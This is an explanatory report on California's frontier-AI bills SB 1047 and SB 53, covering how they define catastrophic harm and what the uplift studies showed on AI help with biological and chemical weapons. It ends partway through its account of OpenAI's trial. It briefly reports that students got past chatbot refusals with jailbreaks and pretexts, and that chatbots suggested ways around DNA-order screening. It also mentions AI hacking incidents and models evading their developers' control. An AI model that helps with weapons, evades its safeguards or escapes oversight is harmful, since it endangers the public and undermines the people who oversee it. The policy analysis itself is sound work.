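# Weapons and Cyberattack Evidence in the Debates over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

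## What were SB 1047 and SB 53, and why did test results matter to them?

Senate Bill 1047 and Senate Bill 53 are California bills on the safety of the most capable artificial intelligence models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote both. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Both bills addressed the risk that an AI model would help someone carry out a very large cyberattack or an attack with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or would do grave damage while acting on its own. Other state AI laws of the period mostly dealt with harms that people were already reporting, such as deepfakes and discrimination.

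A California bill has an author in the Legislature and often has "sponsors", outside organisations that help shape and promote it. Senator Scott Wiener's press release announcing SB 1047, *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, lists three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth-led group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California. Encode and Economic Security California also sponsored SB 53, along with the Secure AI Project.

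### What SB 1047 would have required

Both bills targeted frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and identified them mainly by the computing power used in training. The final text of the first bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. Anyone who fine-tuned such a model, meaning trained it further, became responsible as a developer if the extra training took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The original version counted only operations. According to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), the cost test was added later because computing keeps getting cheaper, and smaller companies would otherwise have eventually crossed the threshold.

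Starting before training, a developer would have had to guard the model against theft, keep the ability to shut it down completely, and adopt a safety and security protocol. This was a written plan for assessing and reducing the gravest risks, and it had to include a testing procedure. Before releasing the model, the developer would have had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", the bill's term for the mass-casualty or $500 million harms it sought to prevent. The developer would also have had to record the tests and results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk remained.

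From 2026 an outside auditor would have checked compliance every year, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state Attorney General. The Attorney General could have sued for damages and, for violations that caused harm or threatened it imminently, for civil penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30 percent for a repeat violation. The bill left developers to decide which tests to run and what score would count as dangerous, subject to a general duty of reasonable care and any guidance the state or federal government might issue.

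### What SB 53 requires

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is a narrower law focused on transparency. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the computing threshold of 10^26 operations, now counting any later fine-tuning, but drops the $100 million cost test. Its heaviest duties instead apply to "large" developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

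SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework describes how the company decides a model has become dangerous, what it does in response, how it uses outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. With each new frontier model, the company must also publish a summary of its assessments of "catastrophic risk" (SB 53's counterpart to critical harm), including the results. It must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any risks from its internal use of its models, by default every three months.

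Under SB 53, every developer above the computing line, whatever its revenue, must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and calls the bill the "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, which the nonprofit's advocacy arm had sponsored. SB 53 is weaker in that it does not forbid a company to release a risky model, and it requires neither an audit nor a shutdown switch. Both bills protected whistleblowers and provided for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

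### From introduction to signature

Most of the dates and votes below for SB 1047 come from Bustamante (2024), *California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*. On the day of the Assembly vote, Wiener's office gave a slightly different count of 49–15. The dates and votes for SB 53's passage come from the bill tracker FastDemocracy, and its date of introduction comes from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

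| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | Wiener introduces SB 1047 |
| 21 May 2024 | The Senate passes it, 32–1 |
| 15 August 2024 | Wiener amends it substantially after advice from industry |
| 28 August 2024 | The Assembly passes the amended bill, 48–16 |
| 29 August 2024 | The Senate agrees to the amendments, 30–9 |
| 29 September 2024 | Newsom vetoes SB 1047 |
| 7 January 2025 | Wiener introduces SB 53 |
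| 17 June 2025 | The governor's expert group publishes its final report |
| 9 July 2025 | Wiener announces a much expanded SB 53 |
| 12 September 2025 | The Assembly passes SB 53, 59–7 |
| 13 September 2025 | The Senate agrees to the Assembly's version, 29–8 |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 |

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened the expert group that links the two bills, the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace; and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. Their task, according to Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, was to produce a scientific analysis of where frontier models were heading and what risks came with them. The group did not endorse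 a particular bill, but it recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify", in which companies disclose how they manage risk and others can check what they disclose.

SB 53 had until then covered only whistleblowers and CalCompute. Wiener rewrote it around the group's report. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a response to the group's recommendations.

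In September 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 had not covered a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models, and that Wiener considered this a mistake. Two months later, Newsom's office recommended mandatory safety standards, continuing independent oversight and a state power to order an emergency shutdown in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). Several of these recommendations are closer to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, than to SB 53, which he signed.

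### Who lined up where

SB 1047 divided the AI field. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited machine learning researchers, backed it from the start. Anthropic, which the bill would have regulated, gave it measured support after the August amendments. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, lists the opponents as including Google, Meta, OpenAI, technology trade associations, the Democratic members of Congress Nancy Pelosi and Zoe Lofgren, and Fei-Fei Li, who would soon lead the governor's expert group. The startup accelerator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also campaigned against it.

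Opposition to SB 53 was milder. Anthropic and the advocacy group Common Sense Media endorsed the bill. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) recorded opposition from the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it.

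### Why the argument turned on tests

No AI model had caused a catastrophe of the kind either bill described, so legislators could not count past harms as they can count car crashes. In February 2024, they also had no models of the sort SB 1047 proposed to regulate. Wiener's launch release presented it as a reassurance that models above the bill's threshold would be "substantially more powerful than any system that exists today". The Legislature therefore had to use test results from weaker models to judge what stronger ones might do.

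This left legislators with what people in the field call the evidence dilemma. Rules made early might turn out to be mistaken or unnecessary, but proof might come too late. The Assembly committee opened its analysis of SB 53 with this problem. Newsom had raised it the year before in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), where he asked for regulation with a firmer empirical basis. Much of the argument over both bills was therefore about what particular experiments had shown and whether it was reasonable to extrapolate from them.

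Test results also mattered because both bills relied on them to work. Under SB 1047, a developer's own results would have helped determine whether it could lawfully release a model. Under SB 53, the results become public, at least in summary. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this disclosure as the law's main answer to the dilemma, because it gives legislators evidence for later rules. That works only if the companies' tests measure something relevant, and neither bill specified what they should measure.

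### The kinds of evidence

*Model evaluation* is the broadest term and means any structured test of what a model can do, with or without human participants. For example, a developer might give a model 200 multiple-choice questions on virology and compare its score with those of working virologists.

Hacking tests are often *capture-the-flag* (CTF) exercises. The organisers hide a string of characters in a practice computer system that has a deliberate flaw. A solver who finds and exploits the flaw can read the string and submit it as proof of the break-in. Security professionals have long trained on such exercises, so testers can compare a model with people of known skill.

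An *uplift study* tests people instead, measuring how much better they do at a harmful task with an AI model than with the tools they already had. For example, researchers might ask 100 biology students each to write a plan for a difficult laboratory procedure. Half can use only the internet, and the rest can also use a model. Experts then score the plans without knowing who had the model. If the group with the model does clearly better, the difference is the uplift.

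The comparison with the internet reflects the idea of *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds beyond that of existing technology such as search engines. A chatbot adds almost no risk by repeating an encyclopedia's account of how a nerve agent affects the body, but it adds some if it can work out why a particular experiment failed when no website could. Both bills applied this idea by excluding harms that stem from information people could already get elsewhere.

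A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer's own policy calls for stronger safeguards. For example, a policy might require the company to add protections before releasing a model that can substantially help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds. A *system card* is the document in which a developer reports a model's safeguards and test results, such as scores on hacking exercises, when it releases the model. SB 53 allows companies to make their required disclosures in their system cards.

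Much of the confusion in the debate came from treating different sorts of evidence as interchangeable. If a model answers 90 percent of those virology questions correctly, the score shows what information the model can produce, but not whether a novice would know what to ask or could carry out the answer in a laboratory. An uplift study comes closer to answering that because researchers observe people using the model. But they cannot ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use written plans or harmless procedures as stand-ins. How much we can learn about real attacks from the results depends on how good the stand-ins are.

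The gap between test results and real-world harm is narrower for hacking in one respect. A model that can run commands on a computer does not need a person's physical help to carry out an attack, so a test of the model alone is better evidence of what could happen. But a practice system with a planted flaw and no defenders is an easier target than a bank.

Records of real misuse, such as a criminal case or a company's account of why it banned a user, don't rely on stand-ins, but they exist only after someone has tried to do harm. A lack of recorded misuse is also hard to interpret. It might mean that the models don't help attackers, that the safeguards work, that few people want to attempt such things, or that nobody noticed. The first evidence of this kind came from hacking. In the month the Legislature passed SB 53, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter noted a report by Anthropic on criminals'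 use of AI in cybercrime. By November 2026, Singer and colleagues could point to models that had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

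## Which harms did each bill cover?

SB 1047 and SB 53 each defined which harms a developer had to consider, how large a harm had to be to count, and what exceptions applied. These definitions determined which test results were relevant. The drafters changed the wording repeatedly between February 2024 and September 2025, and each change altered what supporters and opponents would have had to prove.

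Two invented cases illustrate the differences. In the pathogen case, a man with no laboratory training spends months taking advice from a chatbot built on a frontier model. He produces a pathogen and releases it, and 80 people die or suffer serious injury. Most of the advice came from published research, but the research was scattered across specialist papers that he would not have found or understood. The chatbot also identified why his attempts kept failing.

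In the malware case, experienced criminals have a frontier model write malware, and they plan and run the attack themselves. They shut down hospital and payment systems across California and cause $2 billion in losses, but nobody dies.

Both bills addressed risks before any harm occurred. SB 53, for example, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" of certain events. Here, a bill "covers" an event if it required developers to take the possibility of that event into account.

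### The four critical harms in SB 1047

SB 1047 applied to "covered models", those above its computing and cost thresholds, and to copies and modified versions of them. The enrolled text, which is the version the Legislature sent to Newsom, counted a harm only if such a model had "caused or materially enabled" it. The California Legislature listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from the creation or use of a CBRN weapon;
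- mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million, from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if the model carried out the attack or provided "precise instructions" for it;
- mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million, from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms to public safety and security of comparable severity.

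The bill did not define "mass casualties". "Casualties" usually includes the injured as well as the dead, but the text set no minimum number for either, so it is unclear whether the 80 victims in the pathogen case would have been enough. For CBRN weapons this was the only measure of size, since the $500 million alternative applied only to cyberattacks and to models acting on their own. A radiological device that killed nobody but made a business district unusable for years would have had to qualify as an "other grave harm".

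The phrase "precise instructions" narrowed the cyberattack category. The June 2024 version of the bill covered any sufficiently damaging cyberattack on critical infrastructure that a model caused or enabled. Under the final wording, general help with programming or an explanation of how a type of attack works would probably not have counted. The weapons category had no such limit and required only that the model had "materially enabled" the harm. The bill did not specify how detailed instructions had to be to count as precise.

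Critical infrastructure meant physical or virtual systems whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the economy, public health or safety "in the state". An attack on a power company elsewhere would have counted only if it seriously harmed California. An attack that did $2 billion in damage to a chain of clothing shops would probably not have counted, because the chain is hard to describe as critical infrastructure.

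SB 1047's category for models acting on their own was based on criminal law, and the drafters had trouble deciding which crimes to include. The February 2024 version covered any conduct that would violate the Penal Code if a human did it. The June amendments limited this to serious or violent felonies. The enrolled version covered crimes that require intent, recklessness or gross negligence, and soliciting or aiding such crimes, but only if the conduct resulted in death, great bodily injury, or damage to or loss of property. The comparison with a human was necessary because these crimes depend on a state of mind, and it is unclear whether a model can have one in the legal sense.

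### "Significantly more difficult" without the model

SB 1047's list of harms changed less during 2024 than the bill's comparison with existing tools, which went through three main wordings. The Legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August, according to the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024).

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the text of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced on 7 February, used the term "hazardous capability". A model had one if people could use it to enable a listed harm in a way "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, gives the same test, so the test survived the first round of amendments.

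This wording put the idea of marginal risk almost directly into law. The natural way to test for marginal risk is an uplift study, but the wording did not define "significantly", so a developer whose study found a 10 percent improvement would have had to decide whether that was enough. It also did not specify whose difficulty counted. Without a chatbot, making a pathogen might be far harder for a novice but no harder for a government laboratory.

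SB 1047's baseline was a world without *covered* models, which still had search engines, libraries, human experts and every AI model below the threshold. In early 2024, every existing model was below it. A study that gave its control group only the internet would therefore have overstated how much a covered model added if older chatbots could also help. By June the baseline also included covered models that qualified for a "limited duty exemption", available to developers who could give reasonable assurance that a model had no hazardous capability.

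Other parts of the February text made the test harder for developers to pass. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it, so testing the released chatbot with its safeguards in place would not have been enough. To escape the bill's main duties, a developer had to "reasonably exclude" the possibility that a model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. An uplift study too small to detect a moderate effect might not have met that standard. As a shortcut, a developer could certify a model as safe if it would score lower on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities.

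The pathogen case would have met this test if a weaker chatbot could not have taught the man the same things. The malware case is doubtful because the criminals were experienced. If they could have written similar software themselves, the developer could argue that its model had saved them time without making the attack significantly easier.

### The stabbing robot and the public-information exclusion

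In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection removed this test. The committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) explains that, under the test, the bill might not cover a stabbing spree by an autonomous robot, because the robot's creator could just as easily have picked up a knife.

The example is a little careless, because a single stabbing spree would hardly have reached $500 million in damage or comparable severity, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The underlying point is sound, though. "Significantly more difficult" is a sensible test for help that a model gives to a person, but it works badly when the model causes the harm itself. If a model stole $600 million on its own initiative by a method that human thieves already use, it would be odd to excuse the developer because human thieves could have done the same.

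According to the committee, Wiener and the bill's sponsors had meant the test to exclude only information that people could easily find elsewhere, for example online. The committee therefore replaced the test with an exclusion for harms that a model had caused or enabled through information that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

The old wording compared what people could do with and without the model, while the new wording compared the model's output with what was already public. A developer could have defended itself with a literature search. If every fact the chatbot supplied appeared in some journal or manual, the developer could argue that the information was public, however long a novice would have needed to find, understand and combine it. An uplift study would have been much less relevant. The exclusion also did not apply to anything a model did on its own, so for autonomous harms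 the bill no longer called for a comparison with existing tools, apart from any implied by the words "caused or enabled".

The committee raised two objections to its own solution. One was that advanced AI would in effect inherit some of the protections that the internet enjoys under Section 230, the federal law that generally shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Unlike a search engine, which leads people to documents that others wrote, a chatbot composes its answer, can adapt it to the person asking and can respond to follow-up questions. Under the June wording, its developer could still have pointed to the original document in its defense. The other objection was that information found online might itself have come from an advanced AI model. If someone posted one model's dangerous answer on a website, every later model that gave the same answer would be repeating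 public information. Wiener agreed to keep working on the language.

The June amendment roughly reversed the results in the two invented cases. The developer in the pathogen case could now point to the published papers. But no paper contained the help with the man's failed attempts, so the outcome would depend on whether that help was what enabled the attack. The malware case became easier to bring within the bill, because newly written software is not publicly accessible information and it no longer mattered directly that the criminals could have written it themselves.

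### "An ordinary person"

The amendments that Wiener announced on 15 August changed the exclusion again, so that it applied only if the information was "reasonably publicly accessible by an ordinary person" from sources other than a covered model. Nathan Calvin, senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that information only people with highly specialised skills could access would no longer be excluded. His example was "the expert synthesis of obscure virology papers" to make and release a biological weapon, which would count as a critical harm.

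This wording made uplift studies relevant again and made the choice of volunteers important. A study of people without scientific training, with a control group using the internet, comes close to measuring what an ordinary person can get without the model. A study of doctoral students in biology is less informative about that. Uplift studies still don't match the exclusion exactly, because it concerned access to information, while they measure how well people perform. Someone may be able to download a paper but not use it. Calvin's example suggests that the sponsors would not have called such a paper accessible, but the bill did not settle this.

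The exclusion did not cover all public information, though people often summarised it that way. A commenter on *My takes on SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that a developer could still be responsible for public information if an ordinary person could not reasonably have obtained it. A commenter on another LessWrong post, *Guide to SB 1047*, thought this standard was too strict for hacking, because "an ordinary person isn't good at writing viruses" and almost any competent coding model would go beyond what ordinary people can find. The commenter feared that the bill would make capable models essentially illegal if users could talk them out of their safeguards, even if the models did more good than harm.

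The bill's other limits partly answer that objection. The attack had to be on critical infrastructure, and a developer could still release a model if the remaining risk was not unreasonable. The bill also excluded harms that the developer's own actions had not caused or materially enabled. Calvin gave the example of a criminal who modifies a safe model until it is dangerous. If the criminal could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch, the original developer would not be responsible. This restored part of the February comparison, since it again mattered what the wrongdoer could have done without the model. Another exclusion covered harm that a model caused in combination with other software, if the model had not materially contributed to that software's ability to cause it.

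The August text only partly addressed the committee's concern about information that came from another AI. A covered model no longer counted as a public source, but a smaller model did, so the developer of a covered model could still use the exclusion if an ordinary person could get the same instructions from a freely available chatbot below the threshold.

Under the enrolled text, the pathogen case is close to Calvin's own example and would have counted if 80 victims amounted to "mass casualties". The malware case is harder. Hospital and payment systems are critical infrastructure, and the losses are four times the minimum, but humans carried out the attack, so the case depends on whether the model provided "precise instructions" for it. Software is a set of instructions to a computer, but the phrase more naturally means directions to a person. The Attorney General could have argued instead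 that the attack fell under the category of comparable grave harms. The developer would have replied that the Legislature deliberately limited the cyberattack category and that the general category should not undo that limit.

### SB 53's catastrophic risk

SB 53 uses numbers instead of the undefined term "mass casualties", and its list of harms does not end with a general category. The table below compares the two most important versions, which are the expanded bill as Wiener amended it on 8 July 2025 and the enacted law, whose definition matches the text of 5 September. Both cover only risks that a developer's work on or use of a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. The July column follows the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis from that month, and the other column follows the law as the California Legislature passed it.

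| | July 2025 version | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | More than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring falls in the value of shares and other equity |
| Source of the harm | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
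| CBRN weapons | Model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing one | Same |
| Cyberattacks | Model conducts one or assists in one | Model conducts one with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision |
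| Loss of control | Model evades the control of its developer or user | Same |
| Public information | No exclusion | Excluded if available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model |

A foundation model is a general-purpose model of any size trained on broad data. The July version's definition covered any foundation model of a large developer, while the enacted definition for the law's main duties covers only frontier models.

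The July version did not directly compare models with existing tools. Its phrase "expert-level assistance" made human specialists the standard instead. A test comparing a model's answers with those of working virologists would have been directly relevant, even if the same answers were in a library. But the bill did not define "expert-level", just as SB 1047 did not define "significantly". An expert's help can mean a correct answer to a written question or months of guidance in the lab, and a model might be able to give the first well before the second.

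In September the drafters restored marginal risk through the public-information exclusion, but its wording differs from SB 1047's in two ways that affect how to read the evidence. First, the law does not mention an ordinary person, so if a model closely repeats a technical paper that a layperson could never follow, the developer can still argue that the information was public. Second, the exclusion depends on the form of the information. A chatbot that combines dozens of scattered papers into a single plan has arguably produced something that was not available in a "substantially similar form".

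The bills also differ in what information they count as already public. Under SB 53, information available only from another foundation model does not count, even if that model is small and free. A study whose control group uses search engines but no chatbots therefore fits SB 53 better than it fit any version of SB 1047. SB 53 also addresses much of the 2024 objection about information from other AI models, although it remains unclear how the law treats a website that reproduces a model's answer.

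The change to the cyberattack clause had the largest effect. In July the clause covered models that could assist in a cyberattack, but the enacted law covers only attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 analysis lists how the drafters had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. It describes how the "dangerous capability" list was merged into the definition of catastrophic risk, but it does not separately mention that assistance with cyberattacks had been dropped.

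The harm must now come from a single incident, so a year of separate ransomware attacks that together cost $1 billion might not qualify, whereas the July wording would have let them count as one scheme. The total now excludes equity, so a fall in a company's share price after a breach does not count. However, lowering the number of victims from more than 100 to more than 50 made the law broader. The committee's summaries describe both figures as deaths, but the text of each version also counts serious injuries.

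SB 53 contains a second definition of catastrophic risk, used only for its whistleblower protections. It has the same thresholds and causes but covers any foundation model, including those trained with too little computing power to count as frontier models, as long as the company has trained or begun training at least one frontier model. SB 1047 had similar protections for employees who warned about models outside its scope, but it defined a critical harm as one that a covered model had caused or materially enabled. Read literally, that definition meant that a model outside the bill could never pose such a risk, so the protection would have had no effect.

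The pathogen case falls outside the July version only because 80 victims are too few, but that number is enough under the enacted law. The developer would then argue that the advice came from published papers. That argument looks weak because the chatbot had combined the papers and diagnosed the man's own failures.

The July version of the bill clearly covered the malware case, because the model had assisted in a cyberattack that cost more than $1 billion and the bill did not require the target to be critical infrastructure. The enacted law clearly does not cover it, even if the losses were $20 billion, because the criminals controlled the attack themselves. The law might cover the attack if they had given a model a target and left it to work alone. That would depend on how much supervision is "meaningful", which the law does not define. Intrusions by AI agents in 2026 made this a practical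 question.

The enacted definition therefore depends on how much a model helps people in the case of CBRN weapons, which uplift studies try to measure, but on what a model can do by itself in the case of cyberattacks. A study showing that a model makes human hackers twice as productive would have no direct bearing on whether the definition is met.

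## What had biology and chemistry studies shown by 2024?

Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, shortly after researchers published the first two controlled experiments on whether chatbots help people plan biological attacks. The earlier evidence consisted mainly of a computer exercise that generated toxic molecules and a one-hour class at MIT in which students questioned chatbots about pandemics. Results on OpenAI's o1 models followed on 12 September 2024, two weeks after the Legislature passed the bill and 17 days before Newsom vetoed it. Only the computer exercise dealt mainly with chemical weapons, and none of this work tested whether AI could help with radiological or nuclear weapons, which the bill also covered.

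### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

The Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss federal institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, holds a conference every two years on scientific advances that might make such weapons easier to develop. For the 2021 meeting, it asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a drug-discovery company in North Carolina, to speak about how AI could be misused. The company had a program, MegaSyn, that designed new molecules and used other models to predict how each would act in the body. The program normally favoured molecules likely to work against a disease and penalised those likely to be toxic. For the talk, the company's researchers changed the scoring to reward toxicity.

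Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues (2022) report in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the altered program generated 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold in less than six hours on the company's own server. The output included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and many new molecules that the models predicted would be more toxic than any publicly known agent. VX's appearance is less surprising because the researchers had steered the search towards compounds like it, but they describe the predicted toxicity of the new molecules as unexpected given the models' training data.

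The study had no human participants or control group, and it measured one model's predictions about another model's output. As the review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out, nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the study showed how easily someone could redirect such a tool, but not how toxic the molecules were. High predicted toxicity also doesn't mean that an attacker could make, store or deliver the substance. Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the prospect of AI inventing chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough of them. This is a marginal-risk objection. A group able to make a new nerve agent could probably make an old one, so a longer list of candidates may add little to the danger.

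Governments still took the study seriously. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the researchers briefed the White House science office. Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, also mentions talks to the Australia Group, through which governments coordinate export controls on chemical and biological materials, and a phone call from the FBI.

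A more basic limitation of the study as evidence for SB 1047 is that the bill would not have applied to MegaSyn, a specialised tool that ran on one company's server and was far below the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations. The study showed that AI might help people find new weapons, while the worry about general-purpose chatbots was mostly that they would help more people obtain known ones. Sandbrink's *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) similarly distinguished chatbots from specialised tools for biological design.

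### An hour with chatbots at MIT

Sandbrink argued that chatbots might teach better than search engines because they can combine many sources, adjust an explanation to a beginner and mention things that the user did not know to ask about. His example was Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult whose biological weapons programme failed in the 1990s. One hypothesis is that the cult's lead scientist, a trained virologist, did not appreciate the difference between a bacterium and the toxin it produces, which a chatbot could have explained in a sentence. But Sandbrink considered it an open question whether the chatbots of mid-2023 taught such subjects better than a search engine did.

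*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an informal test of chatbots in an MIT course on preventing catastrophes. Three groups of three or four students and instructors without scientific training each had an hour to get chatbots to help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open models, and could also use search engines on their own devices.

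The chatbots suggested four viruses with pandemic potential, outlined how scientists make viruses from synthetic DNA, and pointed the students to published laboratory protocols. They also offered ways around the students' lack of laboratory skill and some DNA suppliers' checks on orders. The chatbots gave most of these answers without refusing. Two groups met occasional refusals and got past them with "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. The third group presented itself as worried about laboratory leaks and met no refusals.

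Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little laboratory training. The exercise cannot support a conclusion that strong. It had no group that used only search engines, so nobody can say how much of the material the students would have found without chatbots. It measured what each group reported at the end of the hour, without detailed records or repeated prompts. The paper acknowledges these limits in its methods section, which describes the work as "a qualitative classroom exercise".

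Other parts of the paper also weaken the conclusion. According to the paper, none of the four viruses was an especially likely cause of a deliberate pandemic. The smallpox virus would certainly cause one if released but was out of reach for non-scientists, and the other three probably would not spread widely enough. The paper also concluded that chatbots could not yet guide non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, and the chatbots overlooked an essential requirement for making one of the viruses. The published protocols were so detailed that, in the paper's assessment, the students would hardly have needed a chatbot to explain them. This suggests that the chatbots helped by finding and selecting documents. Whether that help counted under SB 1047 would depend on which version of the public-information exclusion applied.

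The exercise did establish that the safeguards of 2023 did not reliably stop a chatbot from discussing these subjects with people who had no professional reason to ask. The paper recommended that outside specialists test every new model larger than GPT-3 before general release, which would have covered far more models than SB 1047.

The October 2023 study *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* proposed making developers liable when the spread of their models' weights leads to misuse that causes damage above a set threshold. A model's weights are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone who can download them can run and alter the model. SB 1047 was narrower because it did not make developers responsible for every such misuse.

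### RAND's planning exercise

The first controlled experiment came from RAND, a research organisation that works largely on defense and security. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the chatbots available in summer 2023 made plans for a biological attack more workable than plans made with the internet alone. They used red-teaming, in which researchers play the part of an attacker.

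The main experiment had 12 teams of three people. The organisers wrote four scenarios, with attackers ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, and gave each scenario to three teams. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, and the other two also had one of two chatbots, which the report calls LLM A and LLM B. The organisers suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. The teams had seven weeks to write an attack plan, and each member could work up to 80 hours.

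Four biology experts then scored whether the science in each plan would work, and four security experts scored whether the operation would work, both on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The judges discussed their differences before settling on final scores. The main measure, "viability", was the geometric mean of the two scores, so a plan with good biology and a hopeless operation scored lower than one that was mediocre at both.

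| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a chatbot scored an average of 0.22 points lower than teams without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if chatbots made no difference, ordinary variation between teams would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. No plan was good enough for an attacker to carry out.

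Chat records and interviews suggest some reasons. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. One team said it "just saves time". LLM B answered more readily but gave information in small pieces that its users had to check. Mouton and colleagues found some troubling answers, including discussion of how to cause mass casualties, but judged that similar material was readily available online.

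The researchers tested two chatbots with their safeguards on. They did not test a model without safeguards or one fine-tuned for the purpose, although SB 1047 would have required developers to consider modified versions of their models. The main teams were also meant to include a member with experience in biology, so they did not represent people with no relevant background.

Two of the three extra teams that worked on the third scenario had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or chatbots. Both had a chatbot, but their plans ranked last and third from last among all 15. This is weak evidence that the chatbots of 2023 did not make up for a lack of expertise. No comparable team worked without a chatbot, so we can't tell whether, or how much, the chatbots helped these novices.

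The remaining team, whose members were highly experienced with chatbots, wrote the highest-scoring plan. According to its chat records and interviews, the team owed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. Only four experts scored its plan, and they did so without the group discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. With only one team in each cell of the table, differences between people could easily have hidden an effect of the chatbots or created the appearance of one.

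RAND's summary was firmer than the study's design allows. It described the planning of biological attacks as "beyond" what existing models could assist with. Matthew Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its result when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack, because the experiment tested only planning. In the body of the report, which is more careful, Mouton and colleagues wrote that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

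### OpenAI's trial with experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial, with individuals instead of teams. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group could use only the internet. The other half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model.

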